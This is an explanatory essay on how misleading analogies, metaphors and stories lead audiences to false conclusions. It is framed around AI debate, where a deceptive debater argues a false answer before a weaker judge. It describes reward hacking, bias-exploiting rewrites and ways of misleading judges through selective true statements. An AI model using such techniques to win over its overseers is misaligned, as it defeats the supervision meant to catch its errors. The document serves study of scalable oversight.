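# How misleading analogies and narratives lead audiences to false conclusions

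## AI debate, analogies and stories: what the question is

An analogy compares two cases to support a conclusion about one of them. A narrative describes what particular people did and what happened as a result. Teachers, lawyers and advertisers use both, and both can leave an audience believing something false even when every sentence in them is true. Psychologists have studied how this happens in readers, and legal scholars have studied how it happens in juries. AI safety researchers have recently taken up the subject because they want to know which kinds of argument will fool a person or a weaker AI model supervising a more capable system.

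The question comes from AI debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. If misleading analogies and stories help the side with the wrong answer win, a rule against analogies and stories might help, depending on how much the side with the right answer needs them too.

### How AI debate works

Developers train AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers, and the ratings lose their value once the answers are too complicated for a human to judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed bringing in a second system to attack the first one's answer, then letting the first reply, until the dispute comes down to something the human can judge. In the form that many later experiments use, a debate runs like this:

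1. Two AI systems, the debaters, receive the same question.
2. The researchers assign each of them an answer, one true and one false. That makes one the honest debater and the other the deceptive debater.
3. The debaters take turns making short arguments, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which debater is right.
5. The verdict becomes a reward. Training pushes each debater towards whatever wins, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

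The 2018 proposal differs at step 2, where the debaters choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and don't have to lie. Irving and his co-authors assigned sides only for testing, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, training will teach honesty. So the deceptive debater in the experiments stands in for a system that has come to favour a false answer on its own.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never had to think of passports or compare every possible destination, because each debater was looking for the point that would defeat the other's proposal.

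AI debate relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, because the opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not in others, and they foresaw one failure that is directly relevant to stories. Suppose a debater makes two points, one emotionally convincing and one weaker, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under the rules, that should decide the debate, but the judge may still believe the convincing point.

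Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the verdicts of debates to train models. One copy of a Google model solved a mathematics problem, another copy attacked the solution, and a weaker model acting as judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in their post of the same title that after training, the developers keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. It is even acceptable for the critic to lie, as long as the solver ends up correct and well behaved. On this account, a misleading story told in a debate never reaches a user, but it does harm if the wrong answer is rewarded and training makes similar answers more common.

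### Consultancy, and the state of the research

Researchers test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with a condition that has only one expert. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge can question a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. The even split keeps the comparison fair, because a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right half the time. It also makes consultancy a worst-case model of ordinary training on human ratings, where an assistant may be wrong and the rater cannot tell.

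Judges were 84% accurate with debate and 74% accurate with consultancy when the experts were human. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added a useful variant called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer, but neither advocate has seen the other's case. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must come from the debaters answering each other, which is how debate would have to undo a bad analogy.

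As of late 2026, the results for debate are mixed, and better for human judges than for AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy, and weaker AI judges mostly saw no comparable gain from debate. Kenton and colleagues showed that using debate in training curbs reward hacking, in which the system learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, but only on mathematics and only after they capped the length of the critic's replies.

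*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines why debate helps some AI judges and not others. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. No model had to defend an answer it would have rejected. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models the researchers tested, debate beat consultancy by roughly 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on right and wrong solutions. The gain came mostly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. A single critique produced nearly all of it, and further rounds of rebuttal changed almost nothing.

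In the remaining two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges also largely stopped checking. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but did so in only 16–31% with a critic in the transcript. Elasky and colleagues describe such judges as treating the critic's words as testimony to summarise, while the successful judges treated them as claims to verify. They acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a law. Still, the distinction matters for analogies and stories, because a judge can test a piece of code with a counterexample, but it is much less clear how it would check a story.

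### Analogy, example and metaphor

Suppose a carton of milk has stood on the kitchen counter all night, and the question is whether it is safe to drink. The prudent answer is no, but somebody wants to argue for yes.

One way is an analogy: "Leaving the milk out for a night is like leaving the car unlocked for a night. It's careless, but nearly always harmless." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. A source (the car) resembles a target (the milk) in certain known respects and has some further feature, so we conclude that the target has that feature too, or one like it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, says a comparison is an analogy when the same system of relations holds in both cases, even if the things related are not alike. Here, a lapse creates a possible harm in both cases. Gentner adds that the inferences are not guaranteed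 to be correct. This one is wrong because an unlocked car comes to harm only if a thief happens by, whereas the bacteria are already in the milk and multiply all night. The analogy is false because the cases differ in the respect on which the conclusion depends.

An example compares cases of the same kind, as in "We left milk out last Tuesday and nobody was ill." Aristotle already made this distinction. In his argument from example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the speaker uses one or more similar cases to support a general rule, then applies the rule to the new case. A war against neighbours turned out badly for the Thebans, so wars against neighbours are bad, so Athens should not fight Thebes. In his argument from likeness, the speaker goes directly from one case to another, and the listener doesn't have to accept a general rule. Aristotle recommended it against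 an opponent inclined to resist, because the general principle is then harder to see. This can also make a misleading analogy harder to challenge. An opponent can attack "milk left out overnight is safe" as soon as somebody says it, but to attack the comparison with the unlocked car, they must first work out what principle it rests on.

Someone who uses a metaphor, such as "That carton is a time bomb", is not arguing from stated similarities to a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphor* describes metaphor as speaking of one thing as, and in terms of, another, and notes that listeners must work out much of what corresponds to what. The boundary between metaphor and analogy is not sharp, because a metaphor usually rests on some likeness that the speaker could spell out.

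### Narrative, chronology and explanation

We can also describe the same night in the kitchen as a series of events. "The milk came out at nine in the evening and stood there until seven" is a chronology, which gives only the order and the times. "Milk contains bacteria, they multiply at room temperature, and ten hours gives them time for many generations" is a causal explanation. It is about milk in general and mentions no people, and anyone can test it on another carton.

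A narrative has people in it who want things. Rosa came home from a double shift, made her son some cocoa, and fell asleep before she could put the milk away. In the morning she had no money for another carton, so she poured him a glass and worried all day. At four o'clock he ran in, perfectly well, with the prize for spelling. This story links particular events by cause and intention, and has a beginning, a middle and an end. It contains a chronology and could also contain an explanation. But its only evidence about the milk is that one boy did not fall ill, which is no more than the example about last Tuesday offered. The double shift and the prize don't make the next glass any more likely to be safe.

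A storyteller can get every event right and still mislead a judge by inventing the causal links between them, which is another way narratives differ from explanations. If Rosa's son had been sick at four o'clock, the obvious story would be that the milk made him sick, but the sequence of events would not rule out the school lunch.

### False statements and misleading arrangements

A debater can lead a judge to a false conclusion using only true statements. Suppose a carton of milk was left out overnight. If a dishonest debater says, "The milk was in the refrigerator all night," an honest opponent can refute the statement directly. But the dishonest debater could instead say, "The date on the carton is a week away, it smells fine, and it comes from a good dairy." All of this may be true, but the judge assumes that the carton was kept cold, because the date only holds if it was, and reaches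 the same wrong conclusion. The opponent now has no false statement to refute, and has to supply the missing fact and persuade the judge that it outweighs the other three. False analogies and misleading stories often work this way, using true statements such as that the car is usually there in the morning or that the boy was well.

Irving and colleagues tested a simple version of the problem. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued about which digit it was, while a judge program saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. The programs could not lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could pick pixels that made a 5 look like an 8. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one in 88.9% of games, so having opponents select the evidence helped the judge. The successful lies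 clustered on the digits 8 and 9. The researchers attributed this to a rule that let players reveal only the bright pixels of a stroke. To show that a digit is not an 8, an honest player needs to point to a dark spot where an 8 would have a line, and the rule forbade it. This was a toy experiment without language, but in it misleading selection worked best when the honest player could not show that something was absent.

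People judging arguments in ordinary language face a harder task. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective puzzles in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They instructed both debaters to stick to the facts of the story, and each debater opened with facts selected in advance to favour its side. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness of human judgement, for instance by adding jargon, length or a logical fallacy. Across 369 participants, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI model. None of the four techniques was an analogy or a story as such, but the result shows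 that judges can be swayed even when debaters are told to stick to the facts.

### Who gains more

The side with the rewritten speeches gained 8.6 points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Because this figure is an average over both situations, it cannot show whether the device helped debaters with a false case more than those with a true one, which anyone considering a ban would need to know.

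Suppose that stories make a deceptive debater more likely to win, and make an honest debater more likely to win by just as much. A ban then takes the same advantage from each, and the truth is no better placed than before. If stories do more for the deceptive debater, a ban helps the truth. If they do more for the honest one, because a true answer is often hard to follow and a good story makes it clear, a ban hurts. What matters is therefore the deceiver's net gain: what a device adds to the deceptive debater's chance of winning, less what it adds to the honest debater's. (The arithmetic comes later, with the reasons for expecting the gain to be positive.)

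People use analogies to explain true things as well as to deceive, so deceivers' liking for them does not settle the question. Gentner points out that teachers use analogy to introduce electricity and evaporation. The 2018 paper argues for debate partly by comparing it with the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a single move can still tell which of two professionals is better by watching them play.

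The definition also limits what counts as evidence. An experiment in which people believe a claim more readily after hearing a story shows that stories persuade, but it doesn't measure net gain unless the researchers also vary whether the claim is true. Net gain also has to be measured at the verdict, after the opponent has replied. A comparison that is very persuasive in consultancy, where there is no opponent, may have little effect in a debate if the other side can answer in one sentence that milk spoils on its own, while a parked car is lost only if someone steals it.

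## What makes an analogy sound or false

An opponent who objects that milk is not like a parked car has to show that the difference matters. Any two things differ somehow, and nobody would reject the comparison because the car is red and the milk is white. To tell a false analogy from a sound one, we need an account of which differences matter.

### The form of the argument

The argument has this form: the source has features F and property P, the target has F, so the target probably has P too. In the milk argument, F is "somebody carelessly left it exposed overnight" and P is "it came to no harm". The premises can all be true while the conclusion is false, because the form doesn't require F to be relevant to P. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton quotes a 1936 logic textbook by George Joyce, who held that the inference is legitimate only if F and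 P are causally connected.

An analogy can rest on many resemblances and still be unsound. John Stuart Mill thought each resemblance made the conclusion a little more probable unless we knew it to be irrelevant, but whether the resemblances are relevant matters more than how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with", applied to line segments. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to expect the same of congruent line segments, however many such logical parallels we found.

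### Structure mapping

In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) explained how people interpret an analogy without counting resemblances. She separated attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). A listener who hears that an atom is like the solar system pairs the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. The listener then drops the attributes and tries to carry over the relations, and so does not conclude that the nucleus is yellow.

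People also leave out some relations when they draw an analogy. The sun is both more massive and hotter than its planets, but people carry over only the difference in mass when they compare the solar system to an atom. Gentner attributed this to a preference for relations that belong to a connected system, which she called the systematicity principle. Mass, attraction, distance and revolution all depend on one another, but temperature is not part of that system. People likewise prefer to carry over causal relations rather than simple descriptions. Suppose a listener is told that heat is like water, and knows that a vessel of water can have a lid and that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. The listener will carry over the puncture and expect a hole in a warm house to let the heat out.

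An analogy can teach a whole chain of causes at once, but the chain may be wrong for the subject it is meant to explain. When Gentner asked people to interpret comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb", they rated as most apt the ones in which they had found the most relations. She called the plausibility of the resulting inferences "a separate matter".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a closer structural match makes an argument weaker. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Antarctica matches present-day Mars better than it matches the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, which was probably warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had it. The extra resemblance, cold, counts against the conclusion, and a debater could add many resemblances of that kind without making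 the conclusion any more probable.

### Hesse and Bartha on which differences matter

In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse borrowed some terms from John Maynard Keynes to sort what we know about the two cases in an analogy. The positive analogy is the features we know they share, the negative analogy is the known differences, and the neutral analogy is the features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The conclusion always comes from the neutral analogy, since otherwise there would be nothing to infer.

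I think this is the most useful way to see how a misleading analogy works.

In the milk argument, the fact that a car comes to harm only if a thief happens by belongs to the neutral analogy until somebody asks whether the same is true of milk. It then moves to the negative analogy, and the argument fails. A deceptive debater therefore does best when the judge has never considered the decisive difference.

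Hesse required a causal relation in the source between the shared features and the property inferred. She also ruled out any analogy in which the source has an essential property or cause that the target is already known to lack. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, and the theory of fluids depends on the quantity of fluid staying constant. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that the quantity of heat does not stay constant.

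These conditions exclude some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour and its crooked path. Since points attracted the fluid, he suggested that they would attract lightning too. The prediction was a good one, although he knew of no cause linking the twelve shared properties to attraction by points.

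Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, defends two looser conditions. The arguer must state a clear connection between F and P in the source, and nothing known about the target may prevent the same connection from holding there. Usually the connection is that F produces P, but Bartha also accepts a mathematical proof or a reliable correlation, so Franklin's analogy qualifies again. A difference counts against the analogy only if it affects the connection. Bartha imagines an advocate presenting the analogy to a polite and moderately sceptical critic. AI debate is similar, except that a judge makes the final decision.

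Norton doubts that any general conditions can separate sound analogies from false ones. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and inferred that the moon had mountains. In Norton's view, the inference was justified by the fact that light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on the earth. Bartha replies that a fact of this kind is often what the arguer is trying to establish, so the argument can't start from it. Whichever of them is right, someone judging an analogy needs some knowledge of the subject it draws a conclusion about, which a checklist can't provide.

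### The household budget

Politicians often argue that a government must balance its budget because a household must. They are applying a system of relationships from household finances to government finances, and several of those relationships hold for both.

| In a household | In a government | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending more than it earns means borrowing | Spending more than it collects usually means selling bonds | Mostly |
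| Interest payments leave less for other things | Interest payments leave less for other things | Yes |
| A higher income supports a larger debt | A larger economy supports a larger debt | Yes |
| Income stops at retirement or death, so the debts have to be settled | Tax revenue continues, so new borrowing can replace old | No |
| It cannot raise its income by passing a law | It can raise taxes | No |
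| It cannot create money | It can, if it issues its own currency | Depends on the government |

To apply Bartha's conditions, we have to ask why a household must balance its budget, which it must do eventually but not every year. The St. Louis Fed's *Making Sense of the National Debt* (2019) explains that people typically borrow early in life for college or a home, pay the debt down while they work, and live on savings afterwards. They have to repay what they borrow because their earning years end and they can't levy taxes or print money.

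That connection between F and P fails for a national government with its own currency, which expects to collect taxes indefinitely and can refinance its debts as they fall due. The United States ran deficits in 76 of the 90 years before the St. Louis Fed essay appeared. Econlib's *Federal Debt* points out that the US federal government can create dollars to service its debt, while state and local governments cannot. The household comparison is therefore less misleading for a city than for the country as a whole.

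The narrower conclusion that a government's debt cannot grow faster than its economy forever still holds, but it allows for permanent deficits. Suppose an economy produces 100 this year and the government owes 60. If the economy grows by 4% in money terms, it produces 104 next year, and the debt can rise to 62.4 and still be 60% of output. The government can run a deficit of 2.4, including interest, and a slightly larger one each following year if growth continues at that rate. But if the debt grows faster than 4%, the ratio climbs, and lenders may at some point demand higher interest. US debt held by the public averaged 46% of output between 1946 and 2018, but had reached 77% by 2018.

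Deficits can still matter even though a government is not a household. A policy brief from the Levy Economics Institute comes close to denying this when it argues that the US government can always service its debt and that perpetual deficits are "sustainable". But in a 2019 poll cited in the St. Louis Fed essay, 88% of economists disagreed that countries borrowing in their own currency needn't worry about deficits. Governments that printed money to escape their debts have sometimes caused hyperinflation, as Germany did in 1921–23. Refuting the household analogy removes one argument for a balanced budget but doesn't settle how large a deficit is wise.

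The economist Simon Wren-Lewis repeatedly criticised the household analogy during Britain's austerity years, but he still thinks a blanket ban would go too far. He writes on his blog, Mainly Macro (2023), that household comparisons sometimes help audiences and are sometimes "terribly misleading".

### Some hard cases

A false analogy compares cases that differ in the respect that matters, so an analogy can have a false conclusion without being a false analogy. Suppose someone reasons that a bicycle left unlocked for one night will still be there in the morning, since an unlocked car nearly always is. On a quiet street the analogy is sound, because both are safe unless a thief happens to pass. If a thief does pass and takes the bicycle, the conclusion is false even though the reasoning was sound.

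People can use a false analogy reasonably and in good faith. Nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence that light was a wave. Since sound waves travel through air and water waves through water, they inferred that light also needed a medium, which they called the ether. Physicists abandoned the ether after Einstein. By the definition used here, the analogy had always been false, because light differs from sound in the respect at issue, the need for a medium. Yet the physicists argued reasonably from what they knew. Whether an analogy is false depends on the two cases being compared, not on whether the person using it was careless or dishonest.

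A bad analogy can also have a true conclusion. Suppose a government is printing money to cover its deficit while prices double every month. Somebody might argue that it should cut the deficit because no household could live beyond its means for so long. The advice is right for a different reason, since a household's overspending doesn't drive up prices across the country. If an honest debater won with this argument, the judge would reach the correct verdict through reasoning that would support a false answer equally well in another debate.

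Other analogies help explain a conclusion but are poor evidence for it. Comparing heat to water helps a pupil understand why a draughty house gets cold, which the teacher already knows on other grounds. Scientists in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries used the same comparison as evidence about what heat was, and concluded that it was a substance whose total quantity never changed. Joule and others later disproved this by showing that heat and work can be converted into each other. A reasonable test of whether an analogy is only explaining a conclusion is to remove it and see whether the conclusion still has support. If it doesn't, the analogy was being used as proof, and someone needs to defend the connection it relies on.

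An analogy can sometimes be defended by showing that the two systems obey equations of the same form, so that a measurement in one can predict a value in the other. For example, the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, Δv = iR, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, Δp = V̇k. Engineers have used flowing water to predict stresses in a planned structure, within the limits of the idealised equations. The shared mathematics justifies the prediction, and the engineers had to establish separately that it applied to both systems.

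An analogy can also show that an idea deserves testing, which is more than explaining the idea but less than proving it. Franklin ended his list with "Let the experiment be made." Darwin thought the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable only to a very slight degree, and looked for further support in the facts that natural selection could explain. A debate judge usually can't run the experiment but has to give a verdict anyway, so an argument that would justify further investigation may end up deciding the question.

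### What a judge can tell without knowing the target

Norton observes that the false analogies in logic textbooks look false because we already understand the subject. A warning against weak analogies would not have helped a physicist in 1820 much if he thought light needed a medium, because the analogy seemed strong until new facts came in.

Smith and Gentner (2010), in *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference*, separated the fit of an analogy from the truth of its conclusion. In one of their items, a boy kicks the base of a sandcastle and it crumbles. Participants then read that either a wrecking ball or a tennis ball had struck the foundation of a building, and that the building fell down. The structure fits equally well in both versions, but only the wrecking ball could plausibly bring down a building. Across two experiments with 19 students each, well-fitting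 analogies received an average rating of 5.1 out of 7 when the conclusion was plausible and 2.9 when it was not. When the researchers asked only whether the conclusion would follow if the two situations were truly analogous, students accepted 91% of the well-fitting inferences and 12% of the others, and plausibility made no difference.

The students could follow the structure, but they marked down the tennis ball because of what they knew about the target. The experiments did not include people who lacked this knowledge, but a judge who had never come across a tennis ball would have had only the good fit to go on.

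Such a judge can still check part of the analogy. The source is usually familiar, so the judge can ask the debater what connects F to P there and check the answer against experience. Somebody who has had a mortgage can notice, without knowing any economics, that households don't balance their budgets every year. But the judge cannot check whether the connection also holds in the target. For that, the opponent has to supply a fact about the target, explain how it breaks the connection, and give the judge some reason to believe it.

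The New Statesman reported that campaigners at Avaaz, an activist organisation, had trouble answering the comparison of public debt with a credit card, which makes intuitive sense to people. The reply that a government can print money "just doesn't sound realistic". This is only one group's experience, but it suggests that such an analogy can be hard to correct because it draws on something the audience already knows, while the correction asks them to accept something strange.

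Deceptive debaters can exploit the same ignorance to attack a sound analogy. Gentner notes that a battery and a reservoir differ in size, shape and substance, but that the analogy between them holds because both store energy and release it to provide power. A judge who knows what a battery is for will dismiss an objection about its shape. When the target is unfamiliar, an irrelevant difference may sound as serious as a decisive one, and the honest debater has to explain why it doesn't matter.

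## How analogies change what people believe and remember

When someone compares milk left out overnight to an unlocked car, listeners match up the two cases and infer that the milk, like the car, is nearly always safe, even if the speaker never says so. Psychologists have studied how people remember such conclusions and how much analogies and metaphors change people's judgements.

### Remembering something nobody said

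Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, had students in Montreal read about a political dispute over either legalising marijuana or public money for sports stadiums. Some students read three pages with arguments on both sides, and others read a single paragraph. For half the students, the text ended with an analogy. The analogy in the marijuana text was Prohibition, when criminal organisations took over the production and distribution of alcohol. The text did not state that banning marijuana has the same result. A week later, the students wrote down everything they could remember from the text.

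Of the 23 students who had read an analogy, 13 (57%) "recalled" at least one statement that the analogy had only implied, for example, that criminals run the marijuana trade because the drug is illegal. Five of the 21 students who had not read an analogy (24%) wrote something similar. Some of these statements are common knowledge, so the experiment needed a comparison group.

The difference came mostly from the students who had read the long text. Nine of the 12 who saw the analogy recalled something it had only implied, compared with about a quarter of those who did not see it, and only two of the 12 mentioned the analogy itself. Among students who read the short text and the analogy, seven of 11 remembered the analogy, but they were not significantly more likely than the comparison group to recall its implications. Blanchette and Dunbar suggest that readers need enough information about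 the target before they can draw the inference. They concede that the analogy made up a larger share of the short text, which may have made it easier to remember. The groups are tiny, but a debate about a difficult question is more like the three-page text than the one-paragraph text.

The same researchers tested recognition instead of recall in *Representational Change and Analogy* (2002). In four experiments, participants read about a target and then a possible source. When they later had to pick out the sentences they had read from a list, they wrongly picked sentences that the analogy had only implied. This happened after different delays, when the source and target had little in common on the surface, and when the target was unfamiliar, as it would be for a judge less capable than the debaters. Reading times suggested that people drew the inferences while reading about the source rather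 than during the test.

People can misremember an analogy's implications as things they were told, even when they dislike the conclusion. In one experiment, participants read a passage about the position of gay people in society, and half of them also read an analogy with the historical persecution of left-handed people. Those who read the analogy were more likely to misremember its implications as statements from the passage, whatever their prior attitudes towards gay people. Participants with less favourable attitudes thought the analogy was less sound, but it still affected their memory of the passage.

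An analogy may change what readers remember even if nobody points it out. Suppose readers are told that a rich man died in suspicious circumstances and that his nephew immediately flew to Rio, but not whether the nephew was running away or going to the funeral. They tend to remember that he fled if they have just read a similar story about a niece who fled, and that he went to the funeral if the niece came home for one. Most insist that they understood each story on its own. A rule against stated analogies would therefore not cover a debater who described two parallel cases in succession and left the judge to connect them.

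These mistakes make an analogy harder to rebut. An opponent can explain why milk is not like a car, and the judge may agree. But if the judge now remembers "milk left out overnight is usually fine" as one of the facts of the case, the judge has no reason to reconsider it, because it doesn't seem to have come from the analogy.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, people can misremember a statement without being persuaded by it. Blanchette and Dunbar also asked for the students' opinions just after they had read the text, and found no significant difference between those who had read an analogy and those who had not, although a sample of 44 students is too small to detect a modest one. Second, the students wrote from memory a week later, whereas a debate judge usually decides within minutes and can reread the transcript. An honest debater can also point out that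 nobody has given any evidence that the milk is safe, and the judge can check.

### Analogies compared with plain facts

An irrelevant resemblance can influence a decision. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to a fictional international crisis. He varied incidental details so that the crisis recalled either the Second World War or Vietnam. For example, refugees fled in railway boxcars in the Second World War version and in small boats in the Vietnam version. Students who read the Second World War version were more inclined to recommend intervention, although the type of transport has no bearing on whether intervention would work.

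When people are asked to rate arguments, however, they tend to prefer facts to analogies. In *Boosting Analogical Arguments*, Bohan and Keane (2005) asked 15 students in Dublin for arguments they would find convincing for a dozen propositions. Of the 632 arguments, only 17 were analogies. Other students ranked the arguments, and the researchers used the rankings to pick good and bad ones for each proposition, then rewrote each as an analogy. For the proposition that e-books would replace most printed books because they are more convenient, a good factual argument was that e-books are more accessible to an internet audience than paper books. The analogical version made the same point about MP3s and CDs. A bad factual argument was that online classes already exist, and its analogical version was that online music libraries already exist.

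A new group of participants rated how convincing the arguments were, from 1 to 7:

| | Good argument | Bad argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as a fact | 4.66 | 3.55 | 1.11 |
| Stated as an analogy | 3.81 | 3.35 | 0.46 |

Turning arguments into analogies lowered the scores of good arguments by 0.85 points and of bad ones by only 0.2, a drop that was not statistically significant. This shrank the gap between good and bad arguments by more than half. If debate judges behave the same way, analogies would help a deceptive debater by making the better argument harder to recognise.

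This is some of the most relevant evidence on the deceiver's net gain, but it is indirect because the good and bad arguments supported the same propositions. The experiment therefore compared better and worse reasons rather than true and false answers. Participants also saw the analogy in place of the fact, whereas a debater can use both. A second experiment with 120 students also found a general preference for facts, with average ratings of 4.55 for factual arguments and 4.12 for analogies, but all its arguments were meant to be good. In earlier work, Bohan and Keane found that people rated analogies more highly after working out in detail how the two cases corresponded, though never more highly than the facts.

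Adding analogies to facts may make no difference. In *Toward a comprehensive model of analogy in persuasion*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, 140 students read a message with six arguments about the side effects of AZT, an AIDS drug. Different groups saw explanatory analogies with none, two, four or all six of the arguments. The analogies did not significantly change the students' attitudes, how many relevant thoughts they had, or how much they remembered. Every group read all six arguments, so the analogies may have had little to add. They may be more useful to a deceptive debater who has few good arguments.

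### When a metaphor hides a bad argument

A metaphor can also make it difficult to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Ervas, Ledda and colleagues (2018), in *Creative Argumentation*, studied arguments like these:

- A lawyer is a shark. A shark is aggressive. So a lawyer is aggressive.
- A lawyer is a shark. A shark is a fish. So a lawyer is a fish.
- A lawyer is a shark. A shark circumvents obstacles. So a lawyer circumvents obstacles.

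The argument about aggression is sound if "shark" means an aggressive creature throughout. The argument about fish switches from the metaphorical meaning to the literal one, and its absurd conclusion makes the switch easy to notice. The researchers say the argument about obstacles contains the same mistake, which they call the metaphoric fallacy. But this argument has a plausible conclusion, so nothing prompts the reader to look for an error.

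In the first experiment, 147 Italian students read arguments of all three types, some built on metaphors and others on ordinary words with more than one meaning. They judged whether each conclusion followed from its premises. They made the most mistakes on fallacies with plausible conclusions. Among those, they erred more often when the metaphor was familiar than when it was new, perhaps because people hardly notice that a familiar metaphor is a metaphor. A second experiment found that people who already believed the conclusion were more likely to accept the fallacy.

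The students were also more likely to reject sound arguments when these contained metaphors than when they were in literal language. A judge with the same difficulty would give too much credit to a deceptive debater's bad metaphorical argument and too little to an honest debater's good one. Both errors favour the deceptive debater if the two sides use metaphors equally often.

The researchers resist calling people who accept these fallacies simply irrational. Someone who hears that sharks circumvent obstacles can take the whole argument as a metaphor for people who let nothing stop them, and on that reading the conclusion follows. The task also tested logic rather than truth, and a plausible conclusion may well be true even if it doesn't follow from the argument. Still, the task resembles judging a debate, where instead of an absurd claim such as "lawyers are fish", a deceptive debater will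 normally defend a plausible falsehood.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and judgement are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions contained the same crime figures. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" group. The others proposed social reforms, such as improving schools or reducing poverty.

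Hardly any students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked to underline the part of the report that had most affected their answer, most underlined the statistics and only 15 underlined the metaphor. A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphors influenced even people who could no longer remember which one they had read. A judge may therefore sincerely explain a verdict by pointing to the evidence and still have been swayed by a metaphor.

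Thibodeau and Boroditsky then tested how the metaphor worked. Changing a single word in the opening sentence produced a similar difference, with 71% of participants proposing enforcement after reading "beast" and 54% after reading "virus". Having the word in mind was not enough to produce this effect. When participants had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor, about 64% of each group proposed enforcement.

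The metaphor's position in the report also mattered. In another version of the study, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the "beast" group chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" group. When it came at the end, the difference disappeared. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret the information that follows it. If so, a debater would do best to introduce one in the opening speech.

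In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments and could not reproduce the effect. They pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether either metaphor had changed people's views. They added a report that called crime a "problem", and versions without phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which could have reinforced either metaphor. In the first two experiments, they also recorded people's preferences before and after reading.

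None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. The first three, with about 250 people each, had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". Simply reading about crime did change people's minds. In the American experiment that measured preferences twice, the average rose from 0.75 before reading to 1.15 afterwards, with no significant difference between the versions.

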